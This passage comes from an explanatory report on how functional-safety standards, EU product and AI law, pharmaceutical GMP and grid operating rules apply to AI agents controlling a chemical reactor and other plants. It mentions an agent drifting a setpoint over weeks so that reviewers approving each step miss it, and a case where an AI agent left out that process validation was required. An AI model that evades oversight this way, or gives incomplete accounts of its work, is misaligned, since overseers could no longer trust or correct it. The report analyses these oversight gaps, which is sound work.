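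Retraining a neural network is also a software change. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers learned in training, and retraining can replace millions of them without altering any program code. A version check that covered only the code would not detect the change, so anyone certifying a learned component would have to treat the parameters as part of the version.

Using a certified product differently can invalidate the certificate's figures, even if the product itself hasn't changed. The 1 in 4,600 figure above depends on the trip rarely having to act, which would no longer be true if an agent often pushed the reactor to its limit.

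Electrical and explosion-protection approvals address the risk that equipment will cause shock, fire or sparks. In the United States, approval by a laboratory such as UL covers a product as built at the factory. If the owner cuts a hole in the enclosure or swaps the power supply, the laboratory's mark no longer shows that the product complies, and an inspector may have to evaluate it on site. Around the reactor, where toluene vapour may escape, equipment needs approval for explosive atmospheres. Running a network cable for the agent through the wall of a flameproof housing can invalidate that approval unless the cable fitting is a certified type.

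Changing only the software usually leaves these approvals intact, but they can also depend on operating conditions. A motor approved for use with a variable-speed drive often has a minimum speed, because its fan cools it less when it turns slowly. An agent able to run the stirrer's motor below that speed could take it outside its approval without anyone changing a part.

### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

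The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing safety software. The table makes no recommendation about the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

This entry is narrower than a ban on AI in safety systems, though engineers often cite it as one. It appears among methods for handling faults while software runs, such as retrying a failed operation and reconfiguring the system. The standard's catalogue of techniques describes the technique as software that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance decisions. The entry would cover a safety computer that used AI to work around a broken sensor, but not a fixed neural network that decides whether to trip the reactor or an agent that only chooses setpoints. Even for fault correction, "not recommended" allows developers to use AI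 if they can justify the choice to the assessor.

The ordinary requirements of the 2010 edition are a much larger obstacle. They are written for software whose developers write down what it must do, divide it into modules, review each one and trace every requirement to the code that meets it. A neural network trained to recognise a runaway reaction has no module for any particular requirement. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap between AI methods and those that conventional safety standards recommend. It advises developers to fill the gap with other safety arguments, and to take a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe.

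### Technology classes and usage levels

Standards committees have tried to close part of this gap with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024 that classifies AI by what it does and how well engineers can check it. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Because a technical report sets no requirements, products cannot be certified to it.

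The report defines three technology classes. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. A formula with a few coefficients fitted to past batches could qualify, because engineers can check each coefficient against what they know of the chemistry. Class II AI cannot fully meet the existing standards, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough to achieve it.

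A single product can contain components of different classes. In a neural network, the libraries that do the arithmetic are ordinary software and can be class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely class II or III. A vendor could therefore have excellent evidence for most of its code and very little for the model that makes the decisions.

Usage levels describe the AI's role. The reactor examples below are illustrative.

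| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | A model reports that a probe may be drifting |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system whose function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the trip program |
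| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system whose function cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes the display of probe faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An agent's setpoints change how often the trip acts |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control | An agent analyses exported temperature records |

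At levels A1 to C, the report allows a model to learn only during development, because a model that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour its developers tested. A model may continue learning in use only at level D.

#### The reactor agent as setpoint optimiser

An agent that chooses the reactor's setpoint belongs at level C. TR 5469 illustrates that level with nearly the same case, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

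The agent's class determines what the company must do next. A conventional optimiser with a short fitted formula could be class I, in which case existing standards would be enough. A small neural network, trained in advance and then frozen, might be class II and need additional testing and monitoring. An agent built on a large language model is probably class III, since its developers can't analyse its parameters or list the inputs it will receive. For class III systems at level C, the report gives no method that reduces the risk sufficiently.

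The company could still use a language model if it moved the agent to level D, where existing safety standards apply whatever the class. It would have to show that separate, non-learned software prevents the agent from affecting the trip at all. That software would have to block dangerous sequences of permitted setpoints, such as a cold spell followed by warming, as well as keep the setpoint between 60 and 70 °C. With that software in place, the agent could also keep learning between batches.

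#### The same agent as replacement for the trip

Suppose the company instead removes the 85 °C limit and lets a model decide when to stop the reaction. The model is then the safety function, which puts it at level A1 and rules out level D. A language model would again fall in the column for which no method is known. Under the report, a frozen neural network in class II would need an appropriate set of requirements, which the developer has to assemble and defend case by case. The clearest route is a class I formula, which would hardly differ from a conventional trip.

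Comparing the two placements shows a weakness of the grid:

| Role | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the trip (A1) | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known method |
| Setpoint optimiser that can cause trips (C) | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known method |
| Optimiser that cannot affect the trip (D) | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

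The top two rows look the same, although a failed trip can destroy the vessel and a poor optimiser mostly causes shutdowns. The additional requirements for the two should differ, but the grid doesn't show by how much. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a commentary from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, criticised the scheme for ignoring the actual risk of the whole system. It also noted disagreement over defining the classes by compliance with safety standards, because those standards don't yet deal with AI. The criticism about risk is fair, since the grid shows only which kind of argument a company needs. The company still has to analyse its own hazards to find out how strong that argument must be.

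### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition brings the classes into the main standard, but its drafts differ on which ones it covers. The 2025 draft of part 1, on general requirements, covers class I software, covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and omits class III. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, the software draft that Britain's standards body, BSI, put out for comment, applies to class I and then lists classes II and III after a semicolon, without conditions. Read literally, it covers all three, although the sentence looks like an unfinished edit.

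The difference matters less than it might appear to, because a vendor could not use the wording as permission. If part 3 covers class III, a class III product has to meet the requirements of part 3, and class III consists of software that can't meet them.

A note in the part 1 draft is easier to misuse because it allows SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its language model runs on a SIL 3 processor. This would mean that the processor rarely fails in a dangerous way, but it would be no evidence about the model's decisions.

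The final text has reached its last vote, which one standards catalogue lists as closing on 13 November 2026. According to the catalogue's summary of part 1 (IEC, 2026), the new edition clarifies its scope on AI by technology class and limits the related requirements to hazard analysis and references to outside guidance. The part 3 summary (IEC, 2026) lists ten significant changes, none of which concerns AI. Neither summary gives the wording for each class, so the 2025 drafts remain the more detailed guide. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

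The route for class II also depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for part 1, describes planned requirements for AI inside safety functions, for AI tools that help to develop them, and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The reactor would fall into the last group if the agent chose setpoints and the trip stayed as it is. Part 3 will contain worked examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to an ISO/IEC catalogue entry, and at least one more ballot normally follows. If the new IEC 61508 appears first, it will refer developers of class II products to a specification they can't yet buy.

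Even a finished specification would leave questions open for a chemical plant. IEC 61508 mainly serves firms that develop safety devices, while a plant that combines those devices into a trip usually follows IEC 61511. Myklebust and colleagues asked how to divide AI between the two standards and listed steps that neither covers, such as preparing training data, watching for changes in the input data and deciding when to retrain.

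### European law

Standards are voluntary in principle, but European product law requires some safety equipment that uses machine learning to pass an outside assessment. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends both the AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation.

#### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines (broadly, assemblies with powered moving parts) and safety components sold separately for them. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but not of a short list of products that includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For these, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must examine the design,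 the individual unit or the manufacturer's full quality system. If a manufacturer builds a safety system of this kind into a machine, the notified body has to assess only that system.

"Self-evolving" clearly covers a model that continues to learn after sale, but it is less clear whether the term covers one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. A cautious manufacturer would assume it does, because a frozen network also learned its behaviour from data, and an unnecessary assessment costs far less than an illegal sale.

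The regulation adds design requirements for machines that evolve or act autonomously. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

An owner who modifies a machine can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The law treats a company as the manufacturer of the modified machine if it makes a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective devices or changes to the safety control system. Connecting an agent to a packaging robot's speed control could meet these conditions, but letting an agent choose a temperature within existing limits would be much less likely to.

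#### The AI Act's route for safety components

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires third-party assessment of the product. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

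A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. A company that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs for at least six months.

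For models that continue learning, the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the original assessment. The exemption resembles the argument for approving a learning controller once under the rules for plant changes, and has the same weakness.

#### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act divides its Annex I into Section A, whose products come under the full high-risk requirements, and Section B, whose products stay mainly under their own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from A to B to simplify the rules for machines that contain AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body. In principle, manufacturers of these machines no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

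Lawmakers kept AI requirements for machinery but moved them to delegated acts, which are detailed rules under the main law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, explains that the Commission must adopt these acts. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing in May before the final vote, reported that manufacturers may meanwhile use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation. Where no such standard exists, they have to assess risks against current technical standards and the state of the art. The Machinery Regulation itself requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety components, so moving machinery to Section B does not remove that requirement.

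The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) sets out:

| Date | What begins | Previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Unchanged by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including some AI in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |
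| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 |

The 2027 date for Annex III matters to grid operators because the annex covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. It does not list chemical plants.

The reactor vessel is pressure equipment, which is covered by the EU's Pressure Equipment Directive. That directive was in Section A of the 2024 text, and the Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B, so the move may not help the reactor much. The directive counts temperature switches that shut equipment down as safety accessories, which generally need assessment by a notified body. A vendor that sold a learned replacement for the 85 °C trip would therefore probably face the full high-risk duties from August 2028. The setpoint agent is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger people, which fits part of the definition,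 but a company that adds it to an existing plant may not be supplying a component of a product at all.

### Whether to allow learned safety functions

Supporters of learned safety functions can point out that conventional trips ignore a great deal of useful information. The reactor's trip responds to one temperature. It has no measure of how much raw material is in the vessel waiting to react, which determines how hot the contents could get if cooling failed. Suppose that a full charge reacting without any cooling would warm the contents by 60 °C. Then:

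highest possible temperature = current temperature + unreacted share × 60 °C

At 65 °C, the contents could reach 71 °C if a tenth of the charge were unreacted and 95 °C if half were. The present trip would do little to prevent this, because it would close the feed at 85 °C, when the material was already in the vessel, and open a cooling valve that had no water supply. A better function would close the feed at 65 °C as soon as the unreacted share passed one third, since that third could heat the contents by 20 °C, to 85 °C. A model trained on cooling-water temperatures, stirrer load and pressure might estimate the unreacted share throughout the batch.

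Engineers don't need a learned model for this example, though. They can measure the heat the jacket has removed, divide it by the heat the material fed so far should release, and subtract the result from 1. The formula needs corrections for heat losses, but a reviewer can check every term, and existing standards apply. TR 5469 notes more generally that where engineers understand the science behind a function, the model can be transparent and complete enough to show that it meets safety requirements. Where no scientific model exists, this is hard to show. Learned functions are therefore easiest to certify where a formula would work nearly as well.

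The case for learned models is stronger for hazards that nobody has a formula for, such as foam that a camera can see or a failing stirrer bearing that a microphone can hear. The existing safeguard is often an operator, who HSE assumes will fail to respond correctly to 1 demand in 10. A model that missed 1 in 50 would be a clear improvement, and a rule that held it to the standards for conventional software could leave the plant less safe.

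That argument depends on whether anyone can demonstrate the 1 in 50 figure. A reactor that reaches its limit once in ten years supplies almost no examples for training or testing. Engineers can generate thousands in a simulator, but these contain only the faults that someone thought to include, and TR 5469 warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leaves out important cases. Human operators are unreliable too, but they may notice that something is wrong even if they have never seen the fault before.

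False alarms are also a problem. A model that checks the reactor every second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. If it wrongly detected a runaway in one reading in a million, and the errors were independent, it would stop the reactor about 32 times a year. Requiring several consecutive readings to agree would reduce this number, but by less than it would if errors were independent, because whatever caused an error in one second will often still be there in the next. Operators who had lost thirty batches to false trips would want to switch the function off.

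Myklebust and colleagues expected AI to be used inside safety functions only in rare cases. For those cases they showed a design, adapted from TR 5469, in which a supervisor compares the model's output with a safe range and switches to a simple backup when the output leaves it. If the backup can bring the plant to a safe state by itself, the company can base its safety claim on the backup and treat the model as an improvement. Otherwise, the claim depends on the model.

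For the reactor, it is sensible to keep the 85 °C trip and add the learned function beside it, with permission to close the feed but never to open it or delay the trip. If the learned function misses a runaway, the plant is no worse protected than before, provided that neither system can disable a sensor or valve the other uses. This arrangement fits level C, which includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. The company should give the function no credit in its risk calculation and should keep the operator's existing checks. If it later cut those checks because the model had worked well for two years, the model's failure would become critical, and the company would need the evidence it had so far avoided producing.

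## Product quality rules: changing a validated process

Product quality rules can bar an agent from experimenting with a reactor setting even when the setting is safe. Suppose a safety review has cleared the reactor to run at 72 °C, 13 degrees below the trip. The company still could not simply sell a batch made at that temperature, because regulators approve a medicine together with a description of how the company makes it. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow current good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for medicines, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

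Regulators control the process because tests on the finished product miss too much. If 1% of the tablets in a batch are defective, a laboratory that checks 20 of them will find no defect 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Tests also detect only what they are designed to detect. In 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, partly to raise yield and cut costs. The new chemistry could form NDMA, a probable carcinogen that the routine purity tests were not designed to detect. Patients took contaminated valsartan for years before the discovery of NDMA in 2018 led to recalls worldwide. An agent that maximised yield subject to the routine tests would have had no reason to reject the new process.

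### Validation and batch records

Process validation is the evidence that a process, run as written, reliably gives a product that meets its specification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divided it into three stages in its 2011 guidance. In the first, process design, chemists and engineers find out, mostly at small scale, which settings matter and how far each can move. In the second, they run full-size batches under the planned instructions, with extra sampling. In the third, the company monitors every commercial batch for drift. EU regulators generally expect at least three consecutive batches in the second stage, while FDA sets no number. An agent that kept trying new setpoints would be doing first-stage experiments on batches the company intends to sell.

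The detailed US rules are in 21 CFR Part 211, which covers finished medicines. For an ingredient like the one the reactor makes, FDA applies the general GMP clause of the statute and ICH Q7, an international guideline with similar requirements. Under Part 211, a company needs written production procedures, and its quality unit, which is separate from production, must approve any change to them. This approval is in addition to the safety review under management of change.

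Each batch has a record of the equipment used, the measurements, and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. The quality unit reviews the record before releasing the batch and must investigate any discrepancy it can't explain. If an agent chose the temperature, the record would have to show each setpoint, when the agent sent it, and which version of the model was running. Otherwise a reviewer could not tell whether the batch followed the approved instructions.

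Electronic records come under 21 CFR Part 11, which requires validated systems, restricted access and a time-stamped audit trail that preserves earlier entries. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, so an agent can write entries but a person has to sign for the step. The EU counterpart, Annex 11 of its GMP guide, also requires a documented reason when someone changes GMP-relevant data. A language model could always write a fluent reason, but Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that a model's account of its own decision may not describe the computation that produced it.

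### The design space

Companies can get approval in advance for some freedom to adjust a process. Guideline Q8 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree common guidelines, defines a design space as the combination of material properties and process settings that a company has shown to give acceptable quality. The company proposes the design space and the regulator approves it. Moving within it does not count as a change, but moving outside it normally requires a new regulatory approval.

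A design space is more than a list of permitted ranges. Suppose, for illustration, that an unwanted by-product forms in the reactor according to

impurity (%) = 0.01 × hours at temperature × 2^((T − 65)/10)

and that the specification allows 0.15%. Chemists tested 60 to 70 °C with the usual 9 hours, and 7 to 11 hours at the usual 65 °C. Every one of those batches passed.

| Temperature | Hours | Impurity | Result |
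|---|---|---|---|
| 65 °C | 9 | 0.090% | The usual batch |
| 68 °C | 9 | 0.111% | Passes, inside the design space |
| 70 °C | 11 | 0.156% | Fails, although each setting is within its tested range |
| 72 °C | 9 | 0.146% | Passes, outside the design space |

Q8 warns that ranges found by varying one setting at a time do not make a design space. In this example the company would have to file the formula, or a curve derived from it, along with the two ranges. At 70 °C the curve allows up to 10.6 hours, and a careful company would set a shorter limit in case of errors in the formula. An agent that controlled both temperature and time would need the same curve as a limit.

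An agent could therefore move the reactor from 65 to 68 °C for a 9-hour batch without anyone writing to a regulator, but the company's own instructions must allow the move. An inspector may well ask for full-scale evidence if all the validation batches ran at 65 °C. The formula assumes a constant temperature, so an agent that changed the setpoint several times during a batch would be working outside the conditions the chemists studied, unless they had studied such changes too.

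#### A better yield at 72 °C

Suppose the agent's model predicts that 72 °C would raise the yield from 88% to 90%, and a trial batch confirms it. The batch contains 0.146% of the impurity and passes every test. The company still can't sell it, because 72 °C is outside the approved process and higher temperatures may produce impurities that the tests don't cover.

To use the new setting, the company would study the impurities at 72 °C, run new validation batches and start shelf-life tests. In the United States, a manufacturing change that may affect an ingredient's impurities is a major change, and the company must wait for FDA approval before distributing the product. In the EU, the change would probably be a type II variation, the category for major changes, which also needs approval first. If the company sells the ingredient to several tablet makers, it must tell each of them beforehand,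 and each may have to update its own approval.

The trial batch stays in quarantine in the meantime. The company may be able to release the batch after approval if the new validation covers it. Otherwise, the company has to discard it or use it for research. In the EU, the Qualified Person, who certifies each batch of a medicine for sale, may accept an unexpected deviation from the approved process if the product meets its specification and the risk is low. An agent's deliberate choice of 72 °C would be unlikely to count as unexpected.

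Companies can shorten the procedure for a future change by agreeing with the regulator on a protocol for studying it. In O'Connell's (2026) interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Brendan Cuddy, chair of the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), said that the revised EU rules on variations give such protocols and the design space a legal basis. He added that these tools usually depend on a better understanding of the manufacturing process than conventional development provides.

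The extra yield is worth pursuing, because two percentage points over 730 batches a year would equal about 17 more batches. But the company has to find the better temperature only once. After approval, the existing PLC can hold 72 °C with no agent connected, so most of the gain doesn't depend on giving the agent control.

### The EU's draft Annex 22

Annex 11, the EU's guidance on computerised systems, has had no substantive update since 2011, and its drafters did not have machine learning in mind, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI to supplement it. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

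| Type of model | Position in the 2025 draft | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Static (frozen) and deterministic (same input, same output) | Covered, with testing requirements | A frozen neural network picks the setpoint |
| Continues to learn in use | Should not be used in critical applications | An agent retrains itself after each batch |
| Can give different outputs for the same input | Should not be used in critical applications | An agent samples from several possible setpoints |
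| Generative AI, including large language models | Should not be used in critical applications; elsewhere, qualified staff must check that outputs are suitable | A language model picks the setpoint (critical) or drafts a training notice (not critical) |

Engineers can switch off a language model's deliberate randomness, but this would probably not bring the model within the draft's scope, because the draft excludes language models as a class.

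A company might instead argue, as it could under the plant safety rules, that the agent is non-critical because separate software limits it so tightly that its choices affect only yield. The limit here would be the design space, so the argument is only as sound as the design space, and the draft doesn't address this argument. An inspector could reply that reactor temperature directly affects quality, whatever limits surround it.

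#### Test data

For the models it covers, the draft requires test data that represent the full range of intended use, including rare variations, with enough cases in each subgroup for statistical confidence. If the company split the test set from a common pool of data, developers must never have had access to that set. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau objects that most companies have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. This comparison is easier for the reactor, because batch records already show how often production at a constant 65 °C fails.

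The harder problem is that the reactor has almost always run at 65 °C. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of batches will fail under the agent, the company needs 299 test batches in a row without a failure, or about five months of production. If it divides the temperature range into five bands and wants the same confidence in each, it needs 1,495 batches, or two years of production. Old records can't supply them, and the draft discourages companies from generating test data with AI. A chemical model of the process would reduce the number, because engineers could then use results at 64 °C to help predict what happens at 66 °C.

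Before deployment, the company must put the model, the surrounding system and the process under change control. For any later change, it must decide whether to test again, and it must fully justify a decision not to.

#### Human review

The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then define that operator's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output.

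Checking every output can still miss errors that only appear in a series. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of production deviations, with the quality team approving each rating. A review of several months' results showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, when some should have been high. The tool had been trained on a sterile manufacturing site, and the words it relied on were missing at this site, which did packaging. At the reactor, an operator who approved one setpoint at a time could similarly miss an agent moving the temperature towards 70 °C over a month, because each step would look reasonable.

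#### Industry's objections and the regulators' response

EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that many commenters opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as language models. They wanted the requirements to depend on how critical the use is and what controls are in place.

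Drapeau accepts that the draft's controls are sound for conventional models but argues that several can't work for language models. A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. It can't rely on the model's confidence scores, because a fluent false statement can score highly. A vendor may also change a hosted model without notice. He notes that the draft never uses the word "agent". He proposes qualifying a particular person, using a particular version of a system, for a particular task, much as companies already do under GMP for operators whose performance varies.

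This would suit document work better than process control. A reviewer can check a draft report against its sources, but an operator can check a proposed temperature of 68 °C against little more than the permitted range, which software can enforce more reliably. Drapeau's own list of difficulties with language models also supports the regulators' caution, because it describes evidence that a manufacturer can't obtain.

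EMA has moved some way towards the industry's position. Cuddy told O'Connell that the drafting group was considering whether to judge models by their effect on quality and patients, and by how far companies can reduce the risk, rather than by whether they are deterministic. The agency held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists its planned questions, including how to validate adaptive models and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient.

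EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of giving the Commission a final text of the annex in the last quarter of 2026. The *Final Minutes* (2026) of an EMA data steering group's June meeting gave early 2027 for publication. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. A company planning a reactor agent now should assume that a frozen, deterministic model has a clear route and that a language model that controls a setpoint doesn't yet have one.

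### FDA's position on AI in manufacturing

FDA has no separate manufacturing rules for AI. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter consider the existing regulations flexible enough for AI if a company justifies it as it would any other control (*Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks*, 2026). FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in regulatory decisions proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. Another draft from that month, on testing during production, recommends that manufacturers combine predictive process models with measurements of the material or monitoring of the process. For the reactor, this would mean sampling the impurity as well as predicting it.

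The agency's firmest statement is FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 to a Michigan manufacturer. The company had used AI to write specifications, procedures and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit, and it had never validated its process. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that staff said the AI agent had not told them validation was required. FDA rejected the explanation, and the company has since stopped making drugs.

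The letter also says, much more broadly, that an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) singles out this sentence as the most consequential. Taken literally, it would rule out an agent that sends its own setpoints, even within the design space. But the letter was about documents, and FDA has long accepted automatic controllers that move valves without anyone clearing each movement. It is unclear whether FDA would treat a setpoint agent as a controller or an adviser, so a company would be wise to ask before connecting one. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) stresses that the agency does not prohibit AI in GMP work but expects manufacturers to validate it for its purpose.

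### Part approval in the car industry

Carmakers impose similar rules through contracts. Under the production part approval process (PPAP), a supplier sends its customer a file that includes the process steps, an analysis of possible failures, a control plan and measurements from a trial run, normally of at least 300 consecutive parts. The supplier needs approval before it ships parts in volume, and it must notify the customer before changing the process.

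The customer looks at how much room the process leaves as well as whether the parts fit. A common measure is

Ppk = distance from the average to the nearest tolerance limit ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

and a common requirement is at least 1.67, which puts the nearest limit five standard deviations away. Suppose a moulded housing must be 50 mm wide, give or take 0.5 mm, and the machine produces an average of exactly 50 mm with a standard deviation of 0.08 mm. Ppk is 0.5 ÷ 0.24, or 2.1. If an agent raises the plastic's temperature to shorten the cycle and the average width shifts by 0.15 mm, Ppk falls to 1.5. Nearly every housing would still fit, but the process would no longer meet the standard on which the customer approved it.

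A supplier has more room to negotiate than a drug maker, because the customer can accept a deviation without involving a regulator and can have every housing measured if it has doubts. Measurement helps less with welds and heat-treated metal, because an inspector can't fully confirm their strength without destroying the part. Aerospace companies call these special processes and require suppliers to qualify the process itself, often with fixed settings that the supplier can't change without the customer's agreement. An agent adjusting a heat-treatment furnace would therefore face much the same obstacle as one adjusting the reactor.

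## Operating rules for power grids and nuclear plants

Workers can stop a doubtful trial at the medicine reactor by closing the feed, and they usually lose one batch. A power grid has no comparable safe state, because a shutdown is itself the accident that grid rules aim to prevent. In the United States, grid companies must follow standards that NERC (the North American Electric Reliability Corporation) writes and FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves. Nuclear plants have separate rules, and some changes need the nuclear regulator's approval first.

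### Why a grid leaves little room for trials

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Operators track the match through the frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When a power plant drops out, the remaining generators cover the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation, and they slow down. That energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, which gives the initial rate of fall:

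fall in Hz per second = frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Suppose the spinning generators on a 60 Hz grid store 300,000 megawatt-seconds of energy and the grid loses a 2,000 MW plant. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 2,000 ÷ 600,000 = 0.2 Hz per second. In Texas, relays begin disconnecting customers at 59.3 Hz, which this grid would reach in 3.5 seconds if nothing responded. But other generators and batteries respond automatically and usually stop the fall before then. A sudden loss of demand raises the frequency, which can also destabilise a grid, as an energy researcher explains in SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*.

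Voltage problems spread just as quickly. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in a cascade of rising voltages and disconnecting generators that took less than half a minute.

A language-model agent that takes several seconds to answer could not help at that speed, and relays and generator controls already do that work with fixed logic. An agent would more plausibly work over minutes, moving output from one power plant to another or switching lines in and out. Mistakes at this pace are harder to notice because they may cause no harm until a later fault.

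On the afternoon of the 14 August 2003 blackout, alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed without its operators noticing, and over the next hour and a half three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. The regional coordinator couldn't warn the utility in time, partly because its computer model of the grid listed an out-of-service line as working. When another line tripped shortly after four o'clock, a cascade cut off power to about 50 million people within seven minutes.

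### Surviving the loss of any one element

Grid operators guard against such cascades by running the system so that it can lose any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion.

Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 60 MW each, so every limit is met. If one line trips, its 60 MW moves to the other, which then carries 120 MW. That line overheats, sags or trips as well, and the power shifts to a third route. An agent that checked only present limits would accept the original loading, and might even seek it, because carrying more power from a cheap plant saves money. Under the N-1 criterion, the pair may carry only 100 MW in total, or 50 MW each.

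Many lines also have a higher emergency rating for a short period. If each line could carry 125 MW for 15 minutes, an operator might accept 60 MW on each, provided there was a workable plan to reduce the flow by 20 MW within that time. An agent would need both the rating and the plan.

On a real network the power spreads over several routes, and engineers calculate

flow on line A after losing B = flow on A + share × flow on B

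where the share is the fraction of B's power that moves to A. For the two lines alone it is 1. If other routes take 40% of the diverted power, the share is 0.6 and line A ends up with 60 + 0.6 × 60 = 96 MW, which is acceptable. If a crew has taken one of those other routes out for maintenance and the agent's model doesn't show it, the true share may be close to 1 and the calculation gives a false pass.

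Separate controllers can also pass the check individually but exceed the limit together. Suppose the pair carries 90 MW and two agents each ask whether they may add 8 MW. Each finds a total of 98 MW and goes ahead, so the lines carry 106 MW. Something has to check the commands one at a time, against a state that includes those already accepted.

The rule takes a lot of computing. A grid with 5,000 elements needs 5,000 calculations to check every single loss, which takes about 8 minutes at a tenth of a second each. Checking every pair of losses needs about 12.5 million calculations, or two weeks. Learned models could speed this up. According to MeriTalk (2026), a manager at Argonne National Laboratory said that in demonstration projects a new AI grid model had run computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. At that speed, checking every pair would take about five minutes. The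 figure is the laboratory's own, and it does not measure how often the model misses a dangerous case. A utility could use such a model to pick out the worst cases and confirm them by conventional calculation, but it would still miss any dangerous case the model had wrongly dismissed.

*A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, notes that physical law, the N-1 criterion and device settings limit the equipment in advance, and that enforced isolation separates the control network from business systems. However, the systems an agent can reach, its tools and its chain of delegation are determined while it runs. Most of NERC's standards assume that a company can list these beforehand.

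### What an agent giving commands would meet

NERC's standards cover the bulk power system, roughly the network at 100 kV and above and the larger generators connected to it. The standards have no category for an AI agent, so a utility would have to fit the agent into the rules for people and for computers.

#### Certified operators

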